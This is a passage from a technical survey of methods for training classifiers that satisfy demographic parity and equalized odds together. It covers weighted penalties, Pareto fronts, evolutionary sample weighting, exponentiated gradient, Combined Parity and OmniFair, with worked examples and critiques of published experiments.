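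The two gaps also have different scales, since the demographic parity gap is at most 1, while the equalized odds gap is a sum of two differences and can reach 2. If the developer averages the two differences instead of adding them, the switch in the example moves from α = 0.77 to α = 0.65, even though the developer's fairness priorities are the same. Mixing different kinds of penalty creates a larger mismatch. In the earlier calculation, a gap of 0.12 in selection rates was equivalent to mutual information of only 0.0073, so a developer who used a plain gap for one metric and mutual information for the other would be training almost entirely for the plain gap at α = 0.5.

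Developers can put the penalties on a common scale in several ways, none of them neutral:

- Dividing each penalty by its value in a model trained without penalties makes both start at 1. This fails in the two-group example, where the equalized odds gap starts at zero.
- Dividing by the largest possible value always works, but a gap of 0.1 may be easy to close for one metric and costly for the other.
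- Rescaling the gradients to equal length gives both penalties the same pull on the parameters. The lengths change during training, so the developer has to repeat the rescaling, and a gradient that is short because its gap is nearly closed gets magnified.

After any of these, α = 0.5 weights the two penalties equally only on the chosen scale. Reporting the model's two gaps is therefore more informative than reporting the α used to train it.

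### Points that no weight can reach

The switch is an example of a general limitation of weighted sums. We can plot every possible classifier as a point whose coordinates are its error and its two gaps. The Pareto front is the set of classifiers for which no measure can improve without another getting worse. For a given λ and α, all points with the same weighted total lie on a plane, and minimising the total means sliding that plane towards lower values until it only just touches the set of achievable points.

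Where the front curves outwards, the plane touches a single point, and a slight change in the weights tilts the plane and moves that point slightly. Where the front is flat, as it is between the two classifiers in the example, the plane touches either a corner or the whole flat stretch. Where the front has a dent, the plane touches the rim but never the points inside.

Suppose, for instance, that a developer has three models with the same accuracy:

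| | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.24 |

All three are on the Pareto front, since none is better than another on both gaps. But Model 2 never has the lowest weighted sum of plain gaps, because Model 1 has a lower sum whenever α is below 0.72 and Model 3 has a lower sum whenever α is above 0.61. A developer who wanted the first gap below 0.08 and the second below 0.15 would need Model 2 and could not find it by varying α. Squaring the gaps replaces the plane with a curved surface, which selects Model 2 at α = 0.7. The curved surface can reach models in shallow dents in the front but would still miss some in a deeper dent.

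Dents in the front disappear if the developer can choose between classifiers at random, because mixing two classifiers gives every point on the straight line between their error rates. For a single deterministic model, *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* cites a standard result that weighted sums come arbitrarily close to every point on the front if all the objectives are convex functions of the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex. The prediction loss is convex for logistic regression but not for a neural network, and most fairness penalties are not convex.

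With neural networks, gradient descent may also stop at a local minimum, where no small step improves the training objective but a quite different model would. Training runs with α = 0.60 and α = 0.61 can then end at unrelated models, and either one may be worse than the other on every measure. A curve drawn from such runs mixes the effect of α with the effect of the random starting point, so a developer should repeat each setting with several random starts.

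### Sweeping the mixing weight on four datasets

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, use almost the same formula as a tool for negotiation. They want people with different ideas of fairness to state their priorities as weights and then look for a compromise. Their framework has eight metrics, all of them ratios between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, with 1 meaning equality. When only two metrics are active, training minimises

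prediction loss − λ × [α × R_a + (1 − α) × R_b]

The sign is negative because a higher ratio is fairer. The formula also rewards ratios above 1, where the disadvantaged group has the higher average, so a large λ could in principle overcorrect. No ratio in the paper's case studies exceeds 1.

The eight metrics come from three choices: whether to compare whole groups or matched individuals, whether to accept existing differences in qualifications, and whether to include everyone or only people whose true label is positive. Comparing whole groups, including everyone, and not accepting those differences gives demographic parity as a ratio of mean scores. Restricting that comparison to people whose true label is positive gives equal opportunity, but none of the eight metrics is full equalized odds.

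Rahman and colleagues trained a small neural network on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS, a US medical care survey used to predict who will have at least ten medical visits in a year. In their main sweep, they fixed λ and varied α, the mixing weight between the demographic parity ratio and an individual metric, which compares the scores of people from different groups who are similar on one relevant feature. Improving one usually worsened the other. The table's figures come from two case studies that used the version of the individual metric covering only people whose true label is positive. The numbers in each cell are the individual ratio, the demographic parity ratio and the accuracy.

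| Weight on the individual metric | COMPAS (λ = 3) | MEPS (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 / 0.89 / 92.6% | 0.87 / 0.92 / 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 / 0.92 / 95.7% | 0.81 / 0.93 / 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 / 0.94 / 96.3% | 0.72 / 0.95 / 85.4% |

Equal weights again do not give equal results. On MEPS, the demographic parity ratio stays within 0.03 across the table, while the individual ratio changes by 0.15. A stakeholder who negotiated a larger weight for demographic parity would have gained very little on that metric and made the individual ratio much worse.

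Without penalties, the network was 96.6% accurate on COMPAS, whereas Padh and colleagues' network was about 68% accurate. The first network's inputs probably reveal the outcome, so its COMPAS results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a real risk tool would lose.

In a few cases, including COMPAS, putting more weight on a metric made that metric worse. As the weight on the demographic parity ratio approached 1, raising it further lowered both ratios. Rahman and colleagues leave the cause to future work. One possible cause is the shared pull described above. Raising α also takes weight away from the other metric, and if that metric's penalty was doing more to improve both metrics, both get worse. This can happen even at an exact optimum, so it doesn't necessarily mean that training failed.

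Another odd result in the COMPAS case study is that the individual ratio was worse when the individual metric had more weight. With λ = 1 and all the weight on that metric, the ratio was 0.83 and accuracy was 94.3%. With λ = 3 and a weight of 0.9, the metric's total weight was 2.7 times as large, but the ratio was only 0.76 and accuracy was 92.6%. The added demographic parity term may account for some of this. The result is also consistent with training sometimes stopping at a poor local minimum.

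In the paper's sweep of λ, improving a metric lowered accuracy less when the metric started closer to equality. On MEPS, a small λ raised accuracy slightly. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, the curves were erratic, and a developer with so little data could easily mistake noise for the effect of a weight.

### Fairness that only makes one group worse off

Minimizing a weighted sum can meet the developer's goal and still produce a result that members of both groups would reject. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* considers each group's prediction loss instead of the overall loss. A model is on the Pareto front of group losses if lowering either group's loss would raise the other's.

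The study trained logistic regression on three samples from ACSEmployment, a companion to ACSIncome for predicting whether a person has a job, with men and women as the groups. It added a penalty for individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar predictions, and varied the penalty's weight over more than five orders of magnitude. On all three samples, the path of penalised models moved well away from the front, to points where a different model would have predicted better for one group without predicting worse for the other.

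The study's alternative, BADR, has two levels. The lower level trains a model on a weighted sum of the two groups' losses, which keeps the model on the front. The upper level adjusts the two weights to optimise a chosen fairness metric. In the study's experiments, BADR improved the metric more than other methods that stay on the front, such as minimising the worse-off group's loss, and did not reduce accuracy on test data.

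A model can be optimal for the penalised objective, which includes the fairness metric, and still be inefficient for the groups' losses, so the result does not show that penalised training failed at its own task. The experiment also used neither demographic parity nor equalized odds, but the two-group example has the same problem in a stark form. Because the classifier is allowed to treat the groups separately, the one that follows the signal is the most accurate for both groups at once, and the front of group accuracies is a single point. The best classifier under demographic parity lowers group A's accuracy without raising group B's, so it is inefficient by this standard.

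Whether it is waste depends on why the developer wanted equal selection rates. Lower accuracy on the recorded labels may be acceptable if unequal selection is itself the harm or if those labels are biased. A method that stays on the front cannot make that trade, and in the two-group example it could not reduce the demographic parity gap at all.

### Computing the whole front instead of choosing a weight

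A developer who sets α in advance has to state a preference before knowing how much accuracy it will sacrifice. Multi-objective methods first produce many models along the Pareto front, and someone then picks one.

Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, do this with gradients. Like Padh and colleagues' method, theirs combines the gradients of all the objectives into one step with weights that it computes afresh each time. The difference is that it maintains a growing list of models:

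1. Start with five random models.
2. Apply several steps to each model, using different random batches, so that copies of the same model end up in different places.
3. Delete every model that another one on the list beats, and repeat until the list reaches 1,500 models or the training budget runs out.

One study compared a multi-gradient method with the usual practice of solving one constrained problem for each of many tolerances, using logistic regression and a convex measure of demographic parity. Between 70% and 80% of the models from the constrained method were worse than another model from the same method. After those were removed, the constrained method's remaining models were slightly better individually, but the multi-gradient method covered the Pareto front more evenly and took less computing time. On the Adult dataset, the multi-gradient method nearly closed the demographic parity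 gap between men and women and lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Liu and Vicente also trained on three objectives: prediction loss, demographic parity and equal opportunity. They used COMPAS data on violent reoffending, with Black and white defendants as the groups and not reoffending as the positive outcome. The two fairness penalties formed a small Pareto front of their own, where improving one meant worsening the other, only at a medium level of accuracy. Among the least accurate models, one minimised both penalties, and among the most accurate, the penalties rose and fell together.

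Liu and Vicente overstate their result when they conclude that demographic parity and equal opportunity do not conflict on this data. A model that gives everyone the same prediction brings both penalties to zero, so a common minimum at low accuracy exists on any dataset. The agreement at high accuracy follows from the identity for a classifier whose error rates favour the group with the higher base rate. The penalties conflict along the small front in between, and the conflict is mild because equal opportunity is only half of equalized odds. The penalties were also imperfect. In the run with equal opportunity alone, the most accurate model wrongly flagged 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of white ones. When the penalty reached zero, the rates were still 28% and 23%. They trained and tested on the same data, so performance on new defendants could be worse.

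*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* proves that methods that combine the objectives' gradients at each step converge if the step is a weighted average of those gradients and, to first order, makes no objective worse. They converge to a point where no small step improves every objective, but the classifier at that point can be far from fair. In the paper's test on Adult, the objectives were prediction loss and the differences in true and false positive rates. Accuracy ended between 75.7% and 79.0%, not much above the roughly 76% that comes from labelling everyone negative, and the difference in true positive rates remained between 54 and 62 percentage points for every method. The developer set no weights in these runs, so had no way to request a smaller gap.

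### Evolving the weights of training examples

Evolutionary search does not need gradients of the fairness metrics, so it can use the real gaps instead of smooth surrogates. La Cava (2023), in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, uses it to choose sample weights, which set how much each person counts in the ordinary prediction loss. The algorithm trains one model for each of 100 sets of weights, measures error and unfairness, keeps the sets that no other set beats, and recombines and alters them to form the next generation. It works with any classifier that accepts sample weights, including decision trees, which are poorly suited to gradient-based penalties.

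Searching over one weight per person becomes impractical on large datasets. La Cava therefore also evolved a small model that computes a person's weight from attributes such as race and sex, which cut the number of values to find on a sample of Adult from 1,010 to 8. The resulting fronts were about as good as before, though La Cava had expected them to be better. On four datasets, the evolved fronts were generally better than those of GerryFair, a method that needs a separate run for each balance between error and fairness. The exception was one small dataset of school students, where GerryFair was competitive when both methods used boosted trees.

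La Cava's experiments enforced fairness in either false positives or false negatives, one at a time. They left out demographic parity on purpose, because it can be undesirable where group membership is associated with real risk factors. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, filled that gap. They gave the same weight to everyone with the same group and true label, and compared evolved weights with equal weights and with a fixed formula by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders:

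weight = (share in the group × share with the label) / share with both

In the two-group example, the formula gives truly positive people in group A a weight of 0.80 and truly negative people a weight of 1.20. In group B, the weights are 1.33 and 0.86. After weighting, the base rate is 0.40 in both groups. Training on these weights is equivalent to moving group A's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 and group B's from 0.50 to 0.39. Both thresholds move in the right direction, but group A's would have to reach 0.80 for demographic parity, so no one's predicted label changes and the gap stays at 0.12.

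That agrees with what Saini and colleagues found on 11 datasets with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Overall, the formula did not produce significantly better fronts than equal weights, but evolved weights did. With accuracy as the other objective, evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 datasets for demographic parity but on only 2 for equal false negative rates. With a measure of ranking quality in place of accuracy, they beat both on 7 datasets for demographic parity and 5 for equal false negative rates.

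The comparison probably makes the evolved weights look better than they are. Saini and colleagues scored each front by the area of error and unfairness that its models improve on, which rewards a wide spread of models. The evolutionary search tried 1,000 different sets of weights, while each of the two alternatives used a single set with 1,000 random seeds, so its models had little chance to spread out. Saini and colleagues also point out that a model can improve on demographic parity by giving worse outcomes to every group. This may explain part of the evolved weights' advantage on that metric.

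Evolutionary methods can handle several fairness metrics in one run. *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning* (2022) optimised accuracy and multiple fairness measures together on eight datasets, then combined the resulting models into ensembles to balance these objectives. It reports better trade-offs than the methods it was compared with. In *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues searched for trade-offs between accuracy and six fairness metrics on German Credit. For some metrics they found a front of models that trade accuracy against fairness, and for others a single model that was both accurate and fair. However, they compared men with women, and German Credit does not record sex reliably, so the result is weak evidence about either group.

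### Setting the trade-off after training

Computing a front usually requires training and storing many models. In *You Only Debias Once*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a single neural network with two complete sets of parameters, one for accuracy and one for fairness. Each position between them, from 0 to 1, defines a model whose parameters are a weighted average of the two sets. For each batch, the algorithm draws a random position and trains the averaged model with a fairness penalty proportional to that position. An extra term keeps the two sets from becoming alike. After training, the user can pick any position and get its model immediately.

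The method needs twice the memory of one ordinary model and took 36% longer to train on average. Han and colleagues compared it with 20 separately trained models, each with its own penalty strength, on Adult, ACSIncome, ACSEmployment, a larger census dataset and CelebA. For demographic parity, its accuracy-fairness trade-off curve mostly matched theirs and was often smoother. It also performed comparably when trained for equal opportunity or equalized odds alone.

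The user can choose only among the levels of fairness covered in training. The fair end of the line uses a penalty strength fixed in advance. When Han and colleagues raised that strength from 1 to 5, even the most accurate models on the line were less accurate than the fairest ones had been at 1.

The line trades accuracy against one metric, so it has no counterpart to α. Adding a third set of parameters would turn the line into a triangle, with corners for accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds. Earlier work has trained such shapes for accuracy alone, but Han and colleagues did not try a triangle for fairness. A triangle would let a developer compare values of α without retraining, but every model in it would still come from minimising a weighted sum, so the problems with flat stretches and dents would remain.

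## Setting tolerances and letting the algorithm find the weights

Instead of choosing a fairness strength and a mixing weight, a developer can state the largest acceptable gap for each metric and leave the weights to the algorithm. Training then means minimising the error rate subject to

demographic parity gap ≤ ε₁

difference in true positive rates ≤ ε₂

difference in false positive rates ≤ ε₃

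A tolerance of 0.05 on selection rates allows the same maximum gap on every dataset, whereas the same penalty weight can produce different gaps. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) name this as an advantage over penalties, which control the gap only indirectly, in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*. The developer still has to decide how large a gap to accept on each criterion, and some pairs of tolerances rule out every useful classifier.

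### From tolerances back to a weighted sum

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative number λ that acts as its price, and to minimise

error rate + λ₁ × (demographic parity gap − ε₁) + λ₂ × (difference in true positive rates − ε₂) + λ₃ × (difference in false positive rates − ε₃)

For fixed multipliers, the tolerances only add a constant, so this is a weighted sum like the hand-set one in the previous section. Here, though, the algorithm adjusts the weights during training. After each step it measures every gap and updates

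λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (gap − ε))

The weight on a constraint rises while the classifier violates it and falls, but never below zero, while the gap is smaller than the tolerance. Yaghini and colleagues alternate this update with gradient steps on the model's parameters, and add noise to protect the privacy of the training data. They compute the rates from smooth scores, so the real gap can still exceed the tolerance.

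Training now determines the mixing weight α. Suppose the developer of the two-group example sets the demographic parity tolerance ε₁ to 0.06 and the other two tolerances to 0.10. The best classifier removes 60 positive labels from group A, which leaves differences of 0.096 in true positive rates and 0.024 in false positive rates. Both are within tolerance, so their multipliers are zero, while λ₁ is 0.3. All the weight is therefore on demographic parity (α = 1), although the developer also set limits for equalized odds.

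At that weight, removing any number of labels from 0 to 120 gives the same weighted sum, so no hand-set weight could single out 60. The constraint can specify 60, but the algorithm needs a way to produce a classifier between the two extremes.

### Exponentiated gradient, round by round

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve this by choosing at random among several classifiers. Their method, exponentiated gradient, works with any training algorithm that accepts a weight for each example, including decision trees.

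The first step is to write the fairness requirements as linear inequalities. With two groups, demographic parity becomes four inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each group that keep its selection rate within ε of the overall rate. Equalized odds becomes eight, because the same four apply separately to people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative. Predictive parity doesn't fit this form, because it compares people the classifier has selected.

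Because the inequalities compare each group with everyone, a tolerance of ε allows a gap larger than ε between two groups. The largest allowed gap is ε divided by the bigger group's share of the population, so it can be as much as 2ε. The Fairlearn toolkit, which includes the method, uses the same convention. In the two-group example, a developer who wants a gap of at most 0.06 needs to set ε to 0.03.

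The algorithm then plays a game between two parts of the program, which later work calls the learner and the auditor. Each round has four steps:

1. The auditor gives every inequality a weight. In the first round the weights are equal, so the "too high" and "too low" inequalities for each group cancel out.
2. The learner trains a classifier that minimises the error rate plus the weighted violations.
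3. The auditor measures the new classifier's rates and updates the weights. Before rescaling, it multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the violation, so the most badly broken inequalities gain the most.
4. The program adds the classifier to a list. The result so far is a randomised classifier, which picks one entry from the list at random for each decision.

The error rate and selection rates of such a mixture are averages over the classifiers in the list. This makes the problem convex whatever kind of model the learner trains, and it lets the algorithm reach trade-offs along flat or dented parts of the accuracy-fairness curve that a single weighted sum misses.

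In step 2, the learner doesn't need to know anything about fairness. The program converts the auditor's weights into a cost for each possible prediction, then into an ordinary training set with weighted examples. Suppose the auditor has put a total weight of 0.6 on group A's selection rate being too high. Each positive prediction then costs 0.6 more in group A and 0.6 less in group B. For a truly positive person in group A, a negative prediction costs 1 and a positive one 0.6, so that person's training weight is the difference, 0.4. The four weights are

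| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Group B | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If the extra penalty on positive predictions for group A rose above 1, it would exceed the penalty for a mistake, and the program would train on that group's truly positive people as if they were negative.

Among the 500 people in group A with a positive signal, the 400 truly positive ones now have a total weight of 400 × 0.4 = 160, and the 100 truly negative ones have the same total, 100 × 1.6 = 160. Accepting all 500 therefore gives the same weighted error as rejecting them. If the weight on the constraint is slightly lower, the learner follows the signal, the gap in selection rates is 0.12, and the auditor raises the weight. Once the weight is slightly too high, the learner rejects everyone in group A, group B's selection rate is 0.38 higher, and the auditor lowers the weight again. The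 learner therefore alternates between the two classifiers.

The mixture settles at 88% weight on the classifier that follows the signal and 12% on the one that rejects all of group A. The demographic parity gap is then 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.38 = 0.06, which is the limit, and accuracy is 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.65 = 0.782. This equals the best accuracy calculated earlier for that gap.

A randomised classifier can treat two identical applicants differently. Fairlearn warns users in *exponentiated_gradient.py* that repeated predictions on the same data may differ. A court or a bank may find that unacceptable, so Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid search, which trains one deterministic classifier for each of many weight settings and lets the developer choose among them. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. Using both metrics would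 require three, because the parity adjustment is the same for everyone in a group, while the two equalized odds adjustments depend on the true label. With four groups, equalized odds alone needs six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

### The cap on total weight and the stopping rule

The auditor's weights can add up to at most B. If B is lower than the weight needed to enforce a constraint, the classifier will still violate that constraint. The two-group example needs a total weight of only 0.6 for demographic parity, so B = 20, the value used in the tests described below, is more than enough.

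To decide when to stop, the program checks how much either side could gain by changing its choice. For the learner, it trains a new classifier against the auditor's average weights. For the auditor, it puts the whole of B on the inequality that the mixture breaks most, or no weight on anything if the mixture breaks none. Training ends when neither change would gain more than a threshold ν. Apart from sampling error, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem then guarantees two things:

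- The mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best classifier that meets the constraints.
- The mixture exceeds each tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν) / B.

With B = 20 and ν = 0.01, the excess can be up to 0.051. Raising the cap B lowers this limit, but the theorem's maximum number of rounds grows with B². For demographic parity with two groups and the same values of B and ν, that maximum is about 100 million. Adding equalized odds raises it only to about 160 million, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

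Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default. It can often finish that early because after each round it also solves a linear program to find the best mixture of the classifiers trained so far.

Small cells make the rates in equalized odds noisier, so Agarwal and colleagues add to each tolerance an allowance that shrinks as the number of people used to estimate the rate grows.

They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and a dataset of US law students, enforcing demographic parity or equalized odds with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. On test data, it matched or beat the pre-processing and post-processing methods compared, within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing for either metric left fairness gaps indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had a higher error rate. They state that the method can handle several fairness definitions at once, but they did not test any together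 and left the trade-offs between them as an open problem.

### Combined Parity

In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extended the exponentiated gradient method to more than two classes. They also defined a constraint called Combined Parity, which puts the inequalities for demographic parity and equalized odds in one list. The auditor divides its weight among all the inequalities. The learner's task is no harder than before, because the extra penalties add up to a single number for each combination of group and true label.

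Their version writes separate inequalities for each predicted class. With two groups and two classes, that gives 8 inequalities for demographic parity and 16 for equalized odds. Half of these 24 are duplicates, because a group's rate of positive predictions determines its rate of negative ones.

They also prove that the method converges. After T rounds with n inequalities, the most that the two sides could still gain is at most of the order of

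B × √log(n + 1) / √T + τ

where τ is how far the learner's classifier may fall short of the best one in each round. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, while doubling the number of inequalities hardly changes it. But the theorem only guarantees convergence to the solution of the problem as stated, which may be a useless classifier if the tolerances are too tight.

The tests used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used to test a model trained on the rest. The learner was logistic regression, and the baselines were an unconstrained model and Agarwal and colleagues' method applied to one metric at a time. The groups were men and women in Adult and German Credit, and racial groups in COMPAS. In the next table, the number after ± is the spread across folds.

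| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | |
| No constraint | 0.836 ± 0.004 | 0.185 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.068 |
| Demographic parity only | 0.817 ± 0.006 | 0.018 ± 0.015 | 0.269 ± 0.069 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.822 ± 0.005 | 0.095 ± 0.010 | 0.042 ± 0.038 |
| Combined Parity | 0.829 ± 0.007 | 0.077 ± 0.037 | 0.119 ± 0.094 |
| **COMPAS** | | | |
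| No constraint | 0.675 ± 0.021 | 0.174 ± 0.040 | 0.102 ± 0.031 |
| Demographic parity only | 0.665 ± 0.019 | 0.041 ± 0.029 | 0.061 ± 0.047 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.667 ± 0.017 | 0.047 ± 0.042 | 0.032 ± 0.023 |
| Combined Parity | 0.670 ± 0.020 | 0.063 ± 0.052 | 0.038 ± 0.025 |
| **German Credit** | | | |
| No constraint | 0.752 ± 0.051 | 0.212 ± 0.126 | 0.181 ± 0.161 |
| Demographic parity only | 0.742 ± 0.057 | 0.109 ± 0.065 | 0.106 ± 0.150 |
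| Equalized odds only | 0.748 ± 0.052 | 0.155 ± 0.079 | 0.139 ± 0.116 |
| Combined Parity | 0.746 ± 0.060 | 0.155 ± 0.093 | 0.116 ± 0.147 |

In the original table, the "EO" column (the last one here) stands for equal opportunity, not equalized odds. The original also has an "AO" column, which averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so the two differences can cancel out. No column gives the difference in false positive rates, so readers cannot tell how close any model came to equalized odds.

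On Adult, enforcing demographic parity alone nearly doubled the difference in true positive rates. Combined Parity avoided that increase and, compared with the unconstrained model, cut the demographic parity gap by more than half while losing only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. It lowered the average difference in true positive rates only from 0.140 to 0.119, a small change next to a spread of 0.094. Enforcing equalized odds alone lowered accuracy by another 0.7 points but achieved a similar demographic parity gap and a much smaller difference in true positive rates. A developer who cares about both metrics might reasonably prefer that model.

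All three constrained models shrank both gaps on COMPAS, and the differences between the models were smaller than the spread. The German Credit results are too noisy to rank the methods. Each test fold has only 100 people, and the dataset does not record sex reliably.

Boubekraoui and colleagues also counted how often each method was on the Pareto front of predictive performance and one fairness measure. Across the three binary datasets, equalized odds alone was on the front in 8 of 9 comparisons, Combined Parity in 7 and demographic parity alone in 6. Across seven datasets with three or more classes, equalized odds alone was on it in 18 of 21 comparisons, Combined Parity in 12 and demographic parity alone in 11. Stacking the metrics therefore gave a compromise between them, but did not generally do better than equalized odds alone.

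### Why the combined model was more accurate

On Adult and COMPAS, Combined Parity was more accurate than either constraint alone, even though it imposes both. The difference on COMPAS could easily be noise, but the one on Adult is less likely to be. An added constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, so the runs cannot all have enforced their constraints equally strictly. On Adult, the combined run was more accurate because it enforced each constraint less strictly. It left a demographic parity gap of 0.077, compared with 0.018 for demographic parity alone, and a difference in true positive rates of 0.119, compared with 0.042 for equalized odds alone.

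A likely reason is that the combined run spreads the same capped weight over more inequalities. With B = 20 and duplicates left out, each inequality starts with a weight of 20/5 = 4 for demographic parity alone, 20/9 = 2.2 for equalized odds alone and 20/13 = 1.5 for both together. The net pressure on a gap grows as the auditor shifts this weight from one inequality in each pair to the other, so for the same violation, the pressure towards demographic parity builds up about 2.6 times more slowly in the combined run than in the run for demographic parity alone.

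The cap alone cannot explain gaps this large if the algorithm ran to completion with zero tolerances. The 1 in the limit (1 + 2ν) / B is the most accuracy a mixture could gain by breaking the constraints. On Adult, the gain is only about 0.072 at most, because labelling everyone negative meets both metrics and is 75.7% accurate, while the combined model is 82.9% accurate. A finished run could break an inequality by only about 0.072 / 20 = 0.004, which corresponds to a demographic parity gap of about 0.005 between men and women. The actual gap was 15 times as large.

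This suggests that the combined runs stopped before the auditor's weights had built up. These runs took about 6 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the single constraints, despite having more inequalities to check. On Adult, their demographic parity gap also varied between folds more than twice as much as in any other run, as one would expect if training stopped at different points. The printed algorithm doesn't show whether this happened, because its stopping test takes a maximum over classifiers where the theorem needs a minimum. The learner may also be partly responsible, since logistic regression minimises a smooth loss and can miss the best classifier for a given set of weights.

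The tolerances are another possible cause. The derivation of Combined Parity sets them to zero, but the discussion of the results refers to a parameter δ, which was 0.05 in these tests, as the tolerance. The algorithm also uses δ to set the cap, B = 1/δ. If the tolerance was 0.05, it allowed a demographic parity gap of up to 0.075, because men make up two-thirds of the Adult data. That is almost exactly the gap that remained after the combined run. In that case, the run with demographic parity alone lost accuracy by closing the gap much further than the tolerance required.

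Boubekraoui and colleagues varied the cap δ from 0 to 0.1 and found stable results on most datasets, which is some evidence against the cap as the main cause. But they tested only data with three or more classes, and they reported a single score that averages accuracy and fairness, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. The explanation by shared weight and early stopping therefore remains an inference. Logging the auditor's weights and running every version to the same stopping threshold would test it directly.

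### When no useful classifier meets the tolerances

A classifier can always satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds by giving everyone the same label. If the tolerances are too tight, a fully converged run therefore returns a nearly useless classifier instead of reporting that the constraints are infeasible. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become "vacuous" when fairness definitions contradict each other. For these two metrics the guarantee still holds, but it ensures little more than the accuracy of a constant label.

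A run that stops early or has a low cap returns a classifier that is more useful but breaks the tolerances, and the developer may not notice. When Fairlearn's program reaches its round limit, it returns the mixture that came closest to passing the stopping test, even if none passed. It stores the remaining gain for the developer to inspect, but measuring both fairness gaps on new data is a more direct check.

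Some sets of constraints rule out every classifier. Suppose a hospital requires zero gaps on both metrics, a true positive rate of at least 0.7 and a false positive rate of at most 0.3. If base rates differ, zero gaps on both metrics force the true and false positive rates to be equal, so the classifier can't meet both rate limits. The auditor's total weight then stays at or near the cap. With a high cap, the result approximately minimises the largest violation, which may not be the compromise the hospital would choose.

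A developer can use the earlier bound on the signal to rule out tolerances that are too tight before training. Fairlearn's default tolerance of 0.01 allows gaps of at most 0.02 between two groups, which limits the signal on Adult to 0.20. To keep a signal of 0.5 there, the two allowed gaps must add up to at least 0.10. Even then, the signal may fall short of 0.5 if the data don't predict the label well enough.

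### Searching for the weights with OmniFair

*OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that searches for the weights directly and returns one deterministic model. The developer declares each constraint by giving a rule for forming groups, a metric and a tolerance. Equalized odds takes two declarations, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate, so combining it with demographic parity takes three. Unlike exponentiated gradient, OmniFair also accepts predictive parity, though it can only approximate the weights for that metric.

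OmniFair turns the constraints into weights on training examples, much as Agarwal and colleagues do. For demographic parity in the two-group example, a multiplier of 0.3 produces the same weights of 0.4 and 1.6 as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a single constraint, raising the multiplier never widens the signed gap it is meant to close and never raises training accuracy. The system can therefore double the multiplier until the gap is small enough, then use binary search to find the smallest value that works.

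In their tests, this search was up to 270 times faster than other in-processing methods. With a tolerance of 0.03 for demographic parity alone, logistic regression lost 2.1% of accuracy on Adult, 1.2% on COMPAS and 0.3% or less on two other datasets.

With several constraints, only part of the proof survives. Raising one multiplier still moves its own gap in the right direction if the others stay fixed, but it may widen the other gaps. OmniFair therefore starts with all multipliers at zero and repeats two steps:

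1. Find the constraint that the current model breaks most.
2. Search for the smallest change to that constraint's multiplier that satisfies it, leaving the others alone.

In an example on COMPAS, Zhang and colleagues required demographic parity between Black and white defendants and between Black and Hispanic defendants, each within 0.03. The search set the second multiplier to 0.06, then the first to 0.18, and both constraints held. These constraints are of the same kind, and a classifier can meet both without losing its predictive power. Combining demographic parity with equalized odds is harder, because once the error rates are equal, closing the demographic parity gap makes them unequal again.

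Zhang and colleagues cannot prove that the search will end, so they stop it after five rounds per constraint, which would be 15 rounds for both metrics. If the search has not met the constraints by then, the system reports that it found no solution. In their experiments, the search met all the constraints more often than a grid search did. A failed search does not prove that no such model exists, but the developer at least learns that the tolerances were not met.

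The two-group example shows how a search for a multiplier can fail even when a solution exists. The tolerance is a demographic parity gap of at most 0.06. Any multiplier below 0.3 leaves the gap at 0.12, and any multiplier above 0.3 makes the learner reject all of group A, which creates a gap of 0.38 in the other direction. No multiplier meets the tolerance, but exponentiated gradient does by mixing these two classifiers. With more varied features, the jumps in the gap are smaller and a suitable multiplier is more likely to exist.

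OmniFair checks the tolerances on validation data, so the gaps on new data can still exceed them. When Zhang and colleagues used too small a validation set, the gap on test data rose above the 0.03 tolerance they had set. With larger validation sets, it settled close to 0.03.

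## What experiments find when several metrics are enforced at once

Few experiments enforce demographic parity and full equalized odds on the same classifier, and most of those add predictive parity as a third requirement. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, with two groups and a tolerance of 0.05 for each gap, a classifier can meet or nearly meet demographic parity and equalized odds while losing about one percentage point of accuracy. Adding predictive parity raises the loss to between four and seven points. Adult is harder because its groups' base rates differ more.

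### Choosing the error rates first

Jiang and Dobriban tested all three requirements together with a method called ROCF, which leaves training alone and works on the finished model:

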